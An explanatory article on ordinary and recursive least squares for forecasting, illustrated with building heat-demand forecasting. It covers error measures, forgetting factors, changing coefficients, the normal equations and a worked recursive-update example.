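# Ordinary and recursive least squares for forecasting: squared error, forgetting factors and changing relationships

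## Forecasting with a linear model

Ordinary least squares (LS) fits a linear model to data by choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors, with every observation weighted equally. Forecasters use it to predict something they can't yet observe, such as tomorrow's demand for heat, from things they know in advance, such as tomorrow's weather forecast. Recursive least squares (RLS) reaches a least-squares solution one observation at a time, correcting the old coefficients as each new one arrives. It often includes a forgetting factor, a number that shrinks the weight of old data so that the coefficients can follow a changing relationship.

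For example, someone who runs a heat pump with a hot water tank may want to heat the tank while electricity is cheap. To plan this, they need to know how much heat the building will use over the next day or two. Bacher, Madsen and colleagues (2013), in *Short-term heat load forecasting for single family houses*, forecast heat use for sixteen houses in Sønderborg, Denmark. Every hour, they produced a new forecast for each of the next 42 hours. Ten years later, Bacher, Bergsteinsson and colleagues, in *Onlineforecast*, described a free software package for this kind of forecasting.

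A very small model already does something useful. The package's tutorial, onlineforecast's *setup and use model*, fits the hourly heat demand of one building in the winter of 2010–11 to nothing but a constant and the forecast outdoor temperature. On average over the winter the fit comes out at about

demand = 5.2 − 0.14 × temperature,

with demand in kilowatts and temperature in degrees Celsius. So a forecast of −5 °C gives 5.9 kW and a forecast of +5 °C gives 4.5 kW. Each of these is a point forecast, a single number given in advance for an outcome nobody has observed yet.

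### The model and its horizon

The general form is

y(t+k) = x′β + error.

Here t is the present hour and y(t+k) is the demand k hours from now. The number k is the horizon. The vector x holds the p inputs, or regressors, and β holds the p coefficients that multiply them, so x′β is shorthand for x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₚβₚ. For the building, with the hour of the day and recent demand added to the temperature, the model is

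demand(t+k) = β₀ + β₁ × temperature forecast for t+k + β₂ × demand at t + daily curve at the hour of t+k + error.

Everything in x has to be available at time t. The hour of the day at t+k is known in advance, and the latest demand reading is available. The outdoor temperature at t+k has to be replaced by a forecast, which many papers write as x(t+k|t), "the value for t+k as seen from t". The Danish Meteorological Institute's forecasts in the Sønderborg study came out four times a day and took four hours to compute, so the run that started at midnight reached the forecaster at 04:00. At 03:00 the forecaster still had to use an older run, and a fair test of the model has to use that run too. Using the temperature that actually occurred would make the forecasts look more accurate than they could have been at the time.

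The coefficients can differ between horizons. Suppose the residents have just opened the windows and demand has jumped. The jump is very useful for predicting demand an hour ahead but almost useless for predicting demand at the same time tomorrow, so β₂ should be large for k = 1 and small for k = 24. The simplest way to allow this is to fit a separate regression for each horizon, as Bacher and colleagues did in Sønderborg. With 16 houses and 42 horizons, they had 672 regressions, which shared the same structure but had separate coefficients.

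Their results support this reasoning. Adding a correction based on the latest forecast error improved one-hour forecasts by between 1.3% and 19%, depending on the house, but the average improvement over all horizons was only 0.35% to 6.7%. Solar radiation was also more useful at the one-hour horizon, where the model used mostly observed values. The 24-hour model had to rely on forecasts of solar radiation that were often wrong, so the fitted model gave it little weight.

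An alternative is to fit only a one-hour-ahead model and run it forward, feeding each forecast back in as if it were an observation. This would work well if the model were exactly right. Bacher and colleagues argue in the package paper that because a model is always a simplification, it is better to tune each horizon separately. The drawback of separate tuning is that nothing makes the regression for seven hours ahead agree with the one for eight.

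Separate regressions also affect which data the forecaster can fit on. For horizon k, the newest complete training example pairs the demand observed at t with the inputs that were available at t−k. At a horizon of 24 hours, those inputs are already a day old.

### What "linear" refers to

A linear model is linear in its coefficients, so a forecaster can transform the inputs freely before fitting the regression.

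This is useful for the hour of the day, for example. If x contained the hour as a number from 0 to 23, the model could only make demand rise or fall steadily through the day and then jump back at midnight. Sines and cosines of the hour h avoid this. The inputs sin(2πh/24) and cos(2πh/24) make one smooth wave per day, sin(4πh/24) and cos(4πh/24) make two, and so on. A sum of these Fourier terms, each with its own coefficient, can fit a morning peak and low demand at night. Four pairs add eight columns to x, which the regression treats like any others.

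Splines do a similar job for temperature. Heat demand falls as the weather warms but stops falling once the radiators are off, so a straight line is the wrong shape. A spline basis replaces the single temperature column with several, each nonzero over only part of the temperature range. Their weighted sum is a flexible curve.

Then there are filtered series. A brick house cools slowly, so the heat it needs now depends on the temperature over the past day as well as the present one. A low-pass filter builds this in by replacing the raw temperature u(t) with a running blend,

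x(t) = a × x(t−1) + (1−a) × u(t),

where a lies between 0 and 1. The closer a is to 1, the slower the response. In the Sønderborg houses the best values implied time constants of between 10 and 32 hours, so the houses differed a good deal.

The filter constant a is part of the transformation rather than a regression coefficient. It multiplies past values of x that already depend on a, so least squares can't solve for it directly. The same is true of the number of Fourier pairs and the forgetting factor. The forecaster has to find all three by trial, running the regression with different values and comparing the errors. Once they are fixed, the rest is an ordinary linear regression with a direct solution.

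### Measuring the error

The forecast error e(t+k) is the observed demand minus the forecast, and the squared error is its square. Squaring makes large misses count for much more than small ones, and it's also the reason why least squares aims at the conditional mean, the average outcome given the information available when the forecast is made. To score a whole set of N forecasts at horizon k, the usual measure is the root mean squared error,

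RMSE(k) = √( (1/N) × Σ e(t+k)² ).

Taking the root brings the result back to kilowatts. Errors of 0.5, −0.5 and 2 kW have squares of 0.25, 0.25 and 4. The mean square is 1.5 and the RMSE is about 1.2 kW, although the average size of the errors is 1 kW. Economists more often skip the root and use the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the expected squared error of a forecast of new data.

For the building in the tutorial, the two-input model has an RMSE of 0.82 kW one hour ahead and 0.86 kW at 36 hours, in a winter when demand ranged from roughly 2.4 to 12 kW. Bacher (2023), in *Forecast evaluation*, started from a slightly richer model with filtered temperature and solar radiation, then added a daily curve made of four Fourier pairs. The RMSE dropped from 0.81 to 0.73 kW at one hour and from 0.82 to 0.76 kW at 36 hours, a large gain for eight columns of sines and cosines. Bacher scored both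 models on the same 1,656 hours, leaving out a first week while the coefficients settled. The comparison would mean little if the hours differed, because some are much harder to forecast than others.

An RMSE also depends on which data were used to fit the coefficients. In-sample errors are measured on those same data. Out-of-sample errors are measured on data that nobody had used when the forecast was made, as in real forecasting. The difference between the two can be large. In the lecture slides *Time Series Analysis*, Nielsen (2025) fits a straight line to fewer and fewer recent observations, ending with two. A line has two coefficients, so it passes through both points exactly. The in-sample error is zero, and the fit gives no information about how far off the next forecast will be.

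Less extreme versions of this are common. Adding a column to x can never raise the in-sample sum of squares, because least squares can always set the new coefficient to zero. But it can make out-of-sample forecasts worse, as adding wind speed did for some of the houses in Sønderborg. In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a survey of economic forecasting, Rossi (2021) recommends out-of-sample evaluation to protect against overfitting, but notes that people can mine out-of-sample results too, if they try enough models and report the best.

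RLS estimates the coefficients for each forecast only from earlier data, so its forecasts are out-of-sample by default. In the building example, however, the filter constants and the forgetting factor were tuned on the same winter used to score the forecasts, so the 0.73 kW error is slightly optimistic. Bacher considers overfitting very unlikely because so few values were tuned against so many hours of data, and that seems right for this model. Overfitting would be a greater concern with a short series.

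### When the relationship changes

So far we have treated β as fixed, which is doubtful for a real building. Drift is a gradual change in the true coefficients. For example, heating equipment wears, so each degree of cold requires slightly more heat than it did the winter before. A break is a sudden, lasting change. For example, new tenants keep the rooms warmer and shower at night, which changes both the constant and the daily curve from the day they move in. Bacher and colleagues give wear and new tenants as reasons why energy models need coefficients that can change. Economists use other names for the same two kinds of change. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) distinguishes continuous breaks, in which parameters change often by small amounts, from discrete breaks, in which they change rarely by large amounts.

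Demand can change while β stays the same. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (2026) notes that a building's load pattern can shift rapidly with the weather and with how people operate the building. A cold front changes x, and a good model forecasts the resulting demand with its existing coefficients. An unusual day also doesn't mean that the relationship has changed. One of the Sønderborg houses had an unexplained drop in demand on 23 February 2010 and a peak four days later, which the researchers attributed to the residents. A method that refitted its coefficients to those days would have produced worse forecasts by March.

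Coefficients can also drift because the model lacks an input, even if the building hasn't changed. The Sønderborg researchers first tried a model with only a constant and a daily curve, and no weather inputs. The constant had to rise and fall with the seasons to make up for the missing temperature. Letting coefficients change can often compensate reasonably well for an input missing from x, but adding temperature cut the RMSE by about 14% on average.

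Rossi shows that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. If the building's response to sunshine changes in December, when there is hardly any sunshine, the forecast errors barely change. If the residents become more erratic, the errors grow even though every coefficient stays the same. Forecasters therefore need to check the out-of-sample error, whatever the result of a test for breaks.

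### Four ways of fitting

Suppose the building has been running for 2,000 hours and the forecaster first fitted the model after 1,000. There are four common ways to get the coefficients for the next forecast.

| Way of fitting | Data behind the forecast made at hour 2,000 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fit once and keep the coefficients | Hours 1 to 1,000 | Equal |
| Refit on an expanding window | Hours 1 to 2,000 | Equal |
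| Refit on a rolling window of m = 500 | Hours 1,501 to 2,000 | Equal |
| Update recursively with discounting | Hours 1 to 2,000 | Multiplied by λ for each hour of age |

The λ in the last row is the forgetting factor, a number above 0 and at most 1. With hourly data and λ = 0.995, an observation loses half its weight in about six days.

West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, define the three equal-weight schemes and call them fixed, recursive and rolling. Their "recursive" scheme is the expanding window. This usage is standard in economics but regularly causes confusion, because an expanding window involves no forgetting and the economist may well rerun the whole regression each time. Below, "recursive" refers to the updating method.

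*Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call centres, notes that an expanding window uses more observations, while a rolling window is more robust to breaks but has an arbitrary length. The main advantage of fitting only once is that it takes less work. How much the choice among these equal-weight schemes matters depends on whether the relationship has changed. In simulations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) found that a rolling window of well-chosen length did about as well as the full sample when the relationship was stable, and cut the error by at least 28% relative to full-sample fitting when the relationship broke or drifted. Because these changes were built into the simulations, the results don't show how often they occur in real data.

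Papers that compare "least squares with recursive least squares" are often comparing the first row of the table with the last. Bacher and colleagues present the choice in their package as one between constant coefficients under LS and changing ones under RLS. But RLS with forgetting uses the second thousand hours, which the single fit does not, and it gives less weight to older hours. If it forecasts better, the new data alone may be the reason, in which case an expanding window without forgetting would have given the same gain. The package's scores also favour LS, because its LS errors are in-sample and its RLS errors are out-of-sample.

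Recursion saves computing time and discounting old data lets the coefficients adapt, but these two benefits of RLS are sometimes confused. *Regression Models for Output Prediction of Thermal Dynamics in Buildings* (2016) justifies RLS in a single paragraph by the size of the data set, the need for continual predictions and the ability to respond to recent data. The first two are reasons to update the model instead of refitting it. The third is a reason to give older data less weight, which a forecaster can also do by refitting a weighted regression every hour. *Load Forecasting of Supermarket Refrigeration* (2014) is clearer about the distinction, describing its RLS scheme as a recursive way of computing weighted least squares with exponentially decaying weights.

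Comparing RLS with forgetting to expanding-window least squares, on the same inputs and out-of-sample hours, shows whether, and by how much, discounting older data helps. At λ = 1 the two methods give the same coefficients, apart from a small effect from the recursion's starting values, so any real difference in their errors comes from the forgetting.

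## Why least squares forecasts the conditional mean

LS and RLS both choose their coefficients to minimize squared error, so their forecasts estimate the conditional mean. Suppose a building has a 10 kW electric boiler that, at six in the evening, is off with probability 0.6 and running at full power with probability 0.4. A forecaster could reasonably pick 0 kW, the more likely outcome, or 4 kW, the average. Forecasting 4 kW minimizes the expected squared error, even though demand will be either 0 or 10 kW.

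### Squared error and the mean

Call the outcome Y, its mean μ and the forecast f. The forecast error splits into two parts:

Y − f = (Y − μ) + (μ − f).

Squaring this gives (Y − μ)² + 2(Y − μ)(μ − f) + (μ − f)². Now take the average of each term. The first averages to the variance of Y. In the middle term, μ − f is a fixed number and Y − μ averages to zero, so the whole term vanishes. The last term is a fixed number already. So

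E(Y − f)² = Var(Y) + (μ − f)².

The forecaster controls only the second part, which is zero when f = μ and positive otherwise. For the boiler, μ is 4 and the variance is 0.6 × 4² + 0.4 × 6² = 24. Forecasting 4 gives an RMSE of √24, or 4.90 kW. Forecasting 0 adds 4² = 16 to the mean squared error, which raises the RMSE to √40, or 6.32 kW.

The same argument works when the forecaster knows some inputs x, because it applies separately at each value of x. Kempthorne (2016), in *Prediction*, a set of lecture slides, then averages over x to get

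E(Y − g(x))² = E(Y − m(x))² + E(m(x) − g(x))²,

where g(x) is any forecasting rule and m(x) is the conditional mean at x. Hansen (2022), in *Econometrics*, proves the same result in the chapter *Conditional Expectation and Projection*, and needs to assume nothing about the distribution beyond a finite variance.

The first term on the right is the same for every method that forecasts from the same x. Only better inputs can reduce it, and an extra input can never raise it. For example, if the forecaster learns that the boiler's timer is set for six o'clock, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and the variance falls.

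### Absolute error and the median

Scoring the boiler forecasts by the average size of the error reverses the ranking.

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kW | 4.90 | 4.8 |
| 0 kW | 6.32 | 4.0 |

Raising the forecast from 0 to 1 kW increases the absolute error by 1 if the boiler is off, which has probability 0.6, and reduces it by 1 if the boiler is on, which has probability 0.4. The average error therefore grows by 0.2, and four such steps take it from 4.0 to 4.8. In general, raising the forecast reduces the average absolute error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than below it, so the best forecast is the median. It doesn't matter how far above the forecast the outcome is. If the boiler were rated at 100 kW, the median would still be 0, while the mean would be 40.

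*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly a mismatch between forecast and score can mislead. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters over 100,000 days. One knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true conditional mean. Another always forecast 5, and the third always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 22.73 for the constant 5 and 7.61 for the constant 0.05. But the constant 0.05 did slightly better than the informed forecaster on absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97, and better by a factor of about 18 on absolute percentage error. The informed forecasts were correct means, but the mean does not generally minimize either of those errors. When Gneiting had the informed forecaster give the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86.

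This matters because many organisations don't score forecasts by squared error. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses, from 1995 to 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error and at most 10% used squared error. A company that fits its models by least squares and then chooses among them by percentage error is likely to choose one that forecasts too low.

Which error measures have the mean as their best forecast? Gneiting restates a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1971: under mild smoothness conditions, they are exactly those of the form

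S(f, y) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f),

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards. Geometrically, you draw the tangent to φ at the forecast f and measure how far the curve lies above it at the outcome y. Taking φ(y) = y² gives (y − f)², the squared error. To check that the mean is best for any such φ, average S over the outcomes and subtract the average score for forecasting μ. What remains is φ(μ) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(μ − f), which is again the height of a convex curve above its tangent and so can't be negative.

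The family includes measures very different from squared error, such as y/f − log(y/f) − 1 for positive quantities, which people who forecast financial volatility use. But squared error is the only member, up to a constant multiple, that depends on the forecast error y − f alone.

The mean is not the best forecast for every purpose. If running out of hot water is much worse than heating too much, the owner of the heat pump might want a number that demand will exceed only one time in ten. That number is a quantile, and forecasting it requires a different error measure and a different regression. Similarly, Bacher and colleagues say that someone who wants to tune their package's model by absolute error should change the regression to match, and that this is not trivial.

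### Adding up the hours

The mean has an advantage over the median for planning a whole day because the hourly means add up to the mean of the daily total, whether or not the hours are related. If the boiler has a 0.4 probability of running in each of 24 hours, the 24 mean forecasts of 4 kW add up to a daily mean of 96 kWh.

The 24 medians add up to 0 kWh. If the hours are independent, the median of the daily total is 100 kWh. Although each hourly median is the best forecast of its own hour under absolute error, their sum is useless as a forecast of the day. Real heat demand is much less skewed, so the discrepancy would be smaller but generally not zero.

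### The normal equations

The conditional mean is a property of the whole distribution, which no forecaster knows. What they have is n past observations. Least squares replaces the expected squared error with the sum over those observations and restricts the forecasts to the linear form x′b:

SSE(b) = Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ′b)².

Stack the outcomes in a column y and the inputs in a table X with n rows and p columns. The sum is then (y − Xb)′(y − Xb). Zhang (2022), in *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation*, minimizes it in the usual way, by setting the derivative with respect to every coefficient to zero:

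−2X′(y − Xb) = 0, or X′Xb = X′y.

These are the normal equations, p equations in p unknowns. If X′X has an inverse, the solution is

β = (X′X)⁻¹X′y.

Strictly, this is an estimate of the true β, but we'll use the same letter for both where no confusion is likely. Bacher and colleagues print the formula without the transpose marks, as (XX)⁻¹Xy. This must be a typesetting error, since a table with 1,000 rows and 10 columns can't be multiplied by itself.

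Here is the calculation for three invented readings: 6.0 kW at −5 °C, 5.0 kW at 0 °C and 4.6 kW at 5 °C. The first column of X is all ones, for the constant, and the second holds the temperatures. Then

- X′X has 3 and 50 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the temperatures sum to 0 and their squares sum to 50;
- X′y has the entries 15.6, the sum of the demands, and −7, the sum of temperature times demand.

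Dividing gives a constant of 15.6/3 = 5.2 and a slope of −7/50 = −0.14, the same line as for the building in the tutorial. The fitted values are 5.9, 5.2 and 4.5, so the residuals are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1.

Those residuals sum to zero, and so do the residuals multiplied by temperature. The normal equations require both, because they leave no linear relationship between the residuals and any column of X. If the forecasts were still too low on cold days in the fitting data, a steeper slope would reduce the sum of squares, so the solution would not yet be a minimum.

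The inverse exists only if no column is an exact linear combination of the others. If a regression includes a constant and the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, many different sets of coefficients give identical fitted values, so the data can't be used to choose between them. With nearly duplicate columns the inverse still exists, but the coefficients are unstable, and this becomes a bigger problem once old data lose their weight in the fit.

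X′X and X′y are sums with one term per observation, so a new observation adds a term to both, which makes recursive updating possible.

The derivation minimizes the sum of squares, while forecasters usually report the RMSE. Dividing the sum by N and taking the root both preserve order, so the coefficients with the smallest sum also have the smallest RMSE. This equivalence holds for one horizon at a time. When Bacher and colleagues tune a filter constant that all horizons share, they add up the RMSEs over the horizons, which can lead to a different value than adding up the squared RMSEs. If one constant gives RMSEs of 1 and 3 at two horizons and another gives 2.1 at both, the first has the lower sum of RMSEs (4 against 4.2) but the higher sum of squares (10 against 8.82).

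### When the true mean is not a straight line

The conditional mean may not be linear in x. In that case, we can find what LS estimates by replacing g(x) with x′b in the decomposition above. The first term doesn't depend on b, so minimizing the expected squared error also minimizes E(m(x) − x′b)², the average squared gap between the line and the true mean. With enough data, the LS fit approaches the closest linear approximation to the conditional mean, where gaps count more at values of x that occur more often.

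Kempthorne has a small example with exact numbers, an assembly line that runs at a quarter, half or full capacity and breaks down up to three times a day. The mean number of breakdowns is 1.20, 2.10 and 2.45 at the three levels, which don't lie on a line. The line runs at full capacity half of the time and at each of the other levels a quarter of the time. Working out the best linear forecast from these figures gives 1.05 + 1.45 × capacity, or about 1.41, 1.78 and 2.50 breakdowns. It's too high at quarter capacity, too low at half, and nearly right at full capacity, where most of the data are. The expected squared error is 0.925, against 0.886 for the true conditional mean. (The slides print 0.0886, having lost a decimal place.)

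So the loss from the wrong shape is about 4% here, and it's easy to avoid. With a constant and two extra columns, one marking half capacity and one marking full capacity, the linear model can reproduce all three means exactly. For inputs that vary continuously, splines and Fourier terms can approximate the conditional mean.

A model with the wrong shape can make the coefficients drift, just as a missing input can. If a building's demand falls with temperature up to 15 °C and is flat above that, a straight line fitted to January's data has the slope of the falling part, and one fitted to May's data has a shallower slope. The slope changes because more of May's temperatures are above 15 °C, even though the building responds to temperature in the same way in both months.

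### Which assumptions matter for forecasting

A forecaster can use least squares to estimate a conditional mean without meeting all the assumptions that textbooks list for it. In his lecture, Nielsen assumes that the errors have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so that the residuals look like white noise. Bacher and colleagues also assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.

Normality is the least important assumption. The proof that the mean minimizes squared error doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so it applies even to the boiler's outcomes, which have only two possible values and are far from normal. Bacher and colleagues call the assumption "not very important". It does matter for prediction intervals if the forecaster computes them from the normal curve. Very long tails can also cause problems, because squaring the errors lets a few extreme hours change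 the coefficients substantially.

Least squares doesn't need equal variance either. Heat demand probably varies more on a winter morning than on a mild night, and Hansen's chapter treats unequal variance as usual in real data. Least squares still estimates the right mean, but less precisely than a regression that gives the noisier hours less weight, and the textbook standard errors are wrong.

Errors in forecasts more than one step ahead can be correlated even when the model is perfect. Suppose demand changes by an unpredictable amount each hour, so the best forecast at any horizon is the current value. The error of a two-hour forecast made at noon is the sum of the changes at 13:00 and 14:00. The error of one made at 13:00 is the sum of the changes at 14:00 and 15:00. Both errors include the 14:00 change, so their correlation is 0.5. For 24-hour forecasts made an hour apart, 23 of the 24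 changes overlap and the correlation is 0.96. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) gives the general result for stationary series, those whose mean and pattern of correlations don't change over time. The errors of optimal k-step linear forecasts follow a moving average of order at most k − 1, so errors k or more steps apart are uncorrelated.

This overlap doesn't bias the coefficients, because everything in x is known at time t and the overlapping changes all come later. But a thousand 24-hour errors carry much less information than a thousand independent ones, so a difference in RMSE between two methods is less certain than it looks. One-step errors are the better place to check for patterns the model has missed, as Bacher and colleagues recommend, because the overlap alone can make 24-hour errors correlated.

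Ignoring correlation between the errors typically makes the coefficients look too certain. In an example from Nielsen's lecture, ordinary least squares gives a trend of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.006. Allowing for correlated errors barely changes the trend, to 0.18, but raises the standard error to 0.010.

Correlated errors do more damage when x contains past outcomes. Suppose the true process is

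y(t) = 0.5 × y(t−1) + e(t), with e(t) = 0.5 × e(t−1) + u(t),

where u is white noise. The input y(t−1) contains e(t−1), and e(t−1) is also part of the error e(t). The input and the error are therefore correlated, and LS attributes some of the persistence in the errors to the input. However much data there is, the estimated coefficient settles at 0.8 instead of 0.5.

This bias is a problem for someone who wants to know how strongly last hour's demand affects this hour's. But 0.8 is the right coefficient for a forecaster who only has y(t−1), since it gives the best linear forecast from that input. The bias is also a sign that older data contain information the model isn't using. Substituting for e(t) turns the process into y(t) = y(t−1) − 0.25 × y(t−2) + u(t), which has white-noise errors. Adding the second lag cuts the expected squared error by about 6%.

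The most important assumption for the rest of the subject is that one β holds for all n observations. If it doesn't, least squares estimates a compromise between the old relationship and the new one. Giving recent observations more weight is one way to move the estimate closer to the current relationship.

### Forecasts fitted to logarithms

Forecasters often fit the logarithm of an outcome Y, because it compresses large values and turns percentage effects into additive ones. The regression then estimates the mean of log Y, and exponentiating that estimate doesn't give the mean of Y.

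In the 2009 US survey data that Hansen's chapter uses, the mean hourly wage is $23.90. The mean log wage is 2.95, which converts back to $19.11, 20% below the mean wage. This is very close to the median wage of $19.23 because log wages are roughly symmetric, so their mean is near their median. Converting the median log wage back to dollars gives the median wage, but the same isn't true of the mean.

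The correction follows from the model. If log Y = x′β + error, and the error is independent of x, then

E(Y given x) = exp(x′β) × E(exp(error)).

The second factor is always at least 1. If the errors are normal with variance σ², it equals exp(σ²/2), so σ = 0.5 means raising every forecast by 13%. This shortcut depends on the errors being normal. If they aren't, the forecaster can estimate the factor by averaging the exponentials of the residuals. Someone who wants medians can leave the correction out, but shouldn't then add up the forecasts over a day.

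### Why the fit looks better than the forecasts

The coefficients (X′X)⁻¹X′y minimize the error on past data only. They partly fit the noise in those observations, which lowers the in-sample error and raises the error on new outcomes.

With a correct linear model, we can calculate both effects. Suppose the errors are independent with variance σ², and treat the inputs as fixed. The fitted values are Hy, where H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′. The systematic part Xβ passes through H unchanged, so the residuals are (I − H) times the true errors, where I is the identity matrix. Their expected sum of squares is σ² times the trace of I − H, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of I is n and the trace of H is p, one for each coefficient. Dividing by n,

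average in-sample squared error = σ²(1 − p/n).

Now draw new outcomes at the same inputs. Each brings fresh noise with variance σ². The fitted values are also off, because of the noise in the old data, with an average variance of σ² × p/n. The two sources of noise are independent, so their variances add:

average squared error on new outcomes = σ²(1 + p/n).

With 10 coefficients and 100 observations, the in-sample error is 0.9σ² and the error on new outcomes is 1.1σ². Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, call the difference, 2σ²p/n, the optimism of the fit. Adding it to the in-sample error gives Mallows' Cp, a standard way of comparing models without holding out data.

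Real forecasts involve new inputs, such as a colder night than any in the data, as well as new outcomes. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that new inputs never lower the expected error of least squares. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) derives an expected error of σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for new random inputs, which is exact when the inputs are normally distributed. For 10 coefficients and 100 observations that is 1.11σ², close to the 1.1σ² expected at the old inputs. With 50 coefficients, the in-sample error is 0.5σ², the error on new outcomes at the old inputs is 1.5σ², and the error at new inputs is 2.02σ².

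These results assume independent observations, which hourly demand readings are not, so for forecasting they are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. The effect is negligible with about ten coefficients and a whole winter of hourly data, but not when the forecaster discards old data. With 10 coefficients, cutting the window from 500 hours to 50 raises the expected squared error from 1.02σ² to 1.2σ² even at familiar inputs, which increases RMSE by about 8%. The shorter window forecasts better only if the relationship has changed enough that including the older 450 hours would add more error than that.

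## How recursive least squares updates the coefficients

Recursive least squares (RLS) adds a multiple of the latest forecast error to each old coefficient. The simplest case is an average, which is a regression on a constant alone. If ten readings have a mean of 5.0 kW and the eleventh is 6.1 kW, the new mean is the old mean plus one eleventh of the difference, or 5.0 + 1.1/11 = 5.1 kW. This calculation doesn't require going back to the first ten readings. RLS makes the same kind of correction with any number of regressors.

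In papers published between 1821 and 1826, Carl Friedrich Gauss showed how least-squares estimates change when a new equation is added. According to Pollock's *Recursive Estimation in Econometrics* (2005), statisticians ignored the method for almost a century and a half. Plackett rediscovered it in 1950, but few people noticed, and Kalman arrived at a more general version in 1960, apparently without knowing about Gauss's or Plackett's work.

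### From the normal equations to a correction

Let R(t) stand for X′X after t observations. This is the information matrix. Let q(t) stand for X′y. A new observation with regressors x and outcome y adds one term to each:

R(t) = R(t−1) + xx′

q(t) = q(t−1) + xy.

Here xx′ is a p-by-p table with the product xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j. The new coefficients solve the normal equations R(t)β(t) = q(t), and the old ones solved R(t−1)β(t−1) = q(t−1). Putting both into the second sum gives

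R(t)β(t) = R(t−1)β(t−1) + xy.

Now replace R(t−1) with R(t) − xx′ and collect the terms that contain x:

R(t)β(t) = R(t)β(t−1) + x(y − x′β(t−1)).

The bracket is the outcome minus the forecast from the old coefficients, which is the forecast error e. Multiplying through by P(t), the inverse of R(t), leaves

β(t) = β(t−1) + P(t)x × e.

The vector P(t)x is the gain. Each entry is the amount one coefficient changes per unit of error. When the model has only a constant, x is 1, R(t) is t and the gain is 1/t, as in the average above.

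### Updating P without inverting a matrix

The formula needs P(t), the inverse of a matrix that changes with every observation. But R changes only by xx′, and in that case there is a shortcut, the Sherman–Morrison identity:

P(t) = P(t−1) − P(t−1)xx′P(t−1) / (1 + x′P(t−1)x).

The denominator is a single number, so the update requires multiplication and one ordinary division. To check the identity, write P for P(t−1) and d for 1 + x′Px, and multiply the right-hand side by R(t−1) + xx′. The result is

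I + xx′P − xx′P/d − (x′Px)xx′P/d.

The last two terms add up to −xx′P × (1 + x′Px)/d, which is −xx′P. That cancels the second term and leaves the identity matrix, as it should.

Multiplying the identity by x also gives a simpler expression for the gain,

gain = P(t−1)x / (1 + x′P(t−1)x),

which uses only the old P. Pollock points out that the version with P(t)x looks simpler but loses the computational advantage if the programmer gets P(t) by inverting R(t). Bacher and colleagues first write out the update with R, but their package's code uses the version with P, which gives the same results.

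If the errors are independent with variance σ² and the true coefficients are constant, the forecast error has variance σ²d. The 1 in d comes from the noise in the new outcome, and x′Px comes from the uncertainty in the coefficients. x′Px is large when x is unlike anything in the past data.

For forecasts one step ahead, the whole algorithm is:

1. Take the new regressors x and forecast x′β.
2. When the outcome y arrives, compute the error e = y − x′β.
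3. Compute the vector v = Px and the number d = 1 + x′v.
4. Divide to get the gain, K = v/d.
5. Replace β with β + Ke.
6. Replace P with P − Kv′, and go back to step 1.

### A worked example

Suppose the data points (u, y) so far are (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4). The model is a straight line, so x contains a 1 and the value of u. Then R has rows (3, 3) and (3, 5), and X′y is (8, 11). Inverting R gives P, with rows (0.8333, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and multiplying P by X′y gives an intercept of 1.1667 and a slope of 1.5.

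The next point has u = 3, so x = (1, 3). The steps are:

- The forecast is 1.1667 + 3 × 1.5 = 5.6667.
- The outcome is 8, so the error is 2.3333.
- Px is (−0.6667, 1), so x′Px is −0.6667 + 3 = 2.3333 and d is 3.3333. (It is a coincidence that x′Px equals the error.)
- The gain is (−0.6667, 1)/3.3333 = (−0.2, 0.3).
- The intercept becomes 1.1667 − 0.2 × 2.3333 = 0.7 and the slope becomes 1.5 + 0.3 × 2.3333 = 2.2.
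- The new P has rows (0.7, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.2).

For comparison, we can fit all four points in one batch. R now has rows (4, 6) and (6, 14), and X′y is (16, 35). The inverse of R has rows (0.7, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.2), which matches the updated P. Multiplying it by X′y gives 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 35 = 0.7 for the intercept and −0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 35 = 2.2 for the slope.

The new point lies above the old line and to the right of the other data, so the slope rises and the intercept falls. If the same error had occurred at u = 1, the middle of the first three points, the gain would have been (0.25, 0). The whole line would have moved up by a quarter of the error, with no change in slope.

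The derivation is exact, so recursive least squares without a forgetting factor gives the same forecasts as refitting on an expanding window, apart from the effects of starting values and rounding.

Both methods also adapt more slowly as data accumulates. Every observation adds to R, so P shrinks and each new error moves the coefficients less. After 2,000 hours, one more reading moves an average by about a two-thousandth of the error. Zhang says RLS will eventually stop updating for this reason, and uses this to justify a forgetting factor. Refitting from scratch every hour wouldn't help, because the new reading would still be one of 2,001 with equal weight.

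### What recursion saves

The table compares the computation needed for each new observation, leaving out constant factors. The third column assumes p = 10 coefficients, n = 2,000 past observations and a rolling window of m = 500.

| Method | Order of work | Size in the example | Past observations to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit on all the data | np² | 200,000 | All n |
| Add to R and X′y, then solve the normal equations | p³ | 1,000 | None |
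| RLS | p² | 100 | None |
| Refit on a rolling window | mp² | 50,000 | Latest m |
| Update a rolling window recursively | p² | 100 | Latest m |

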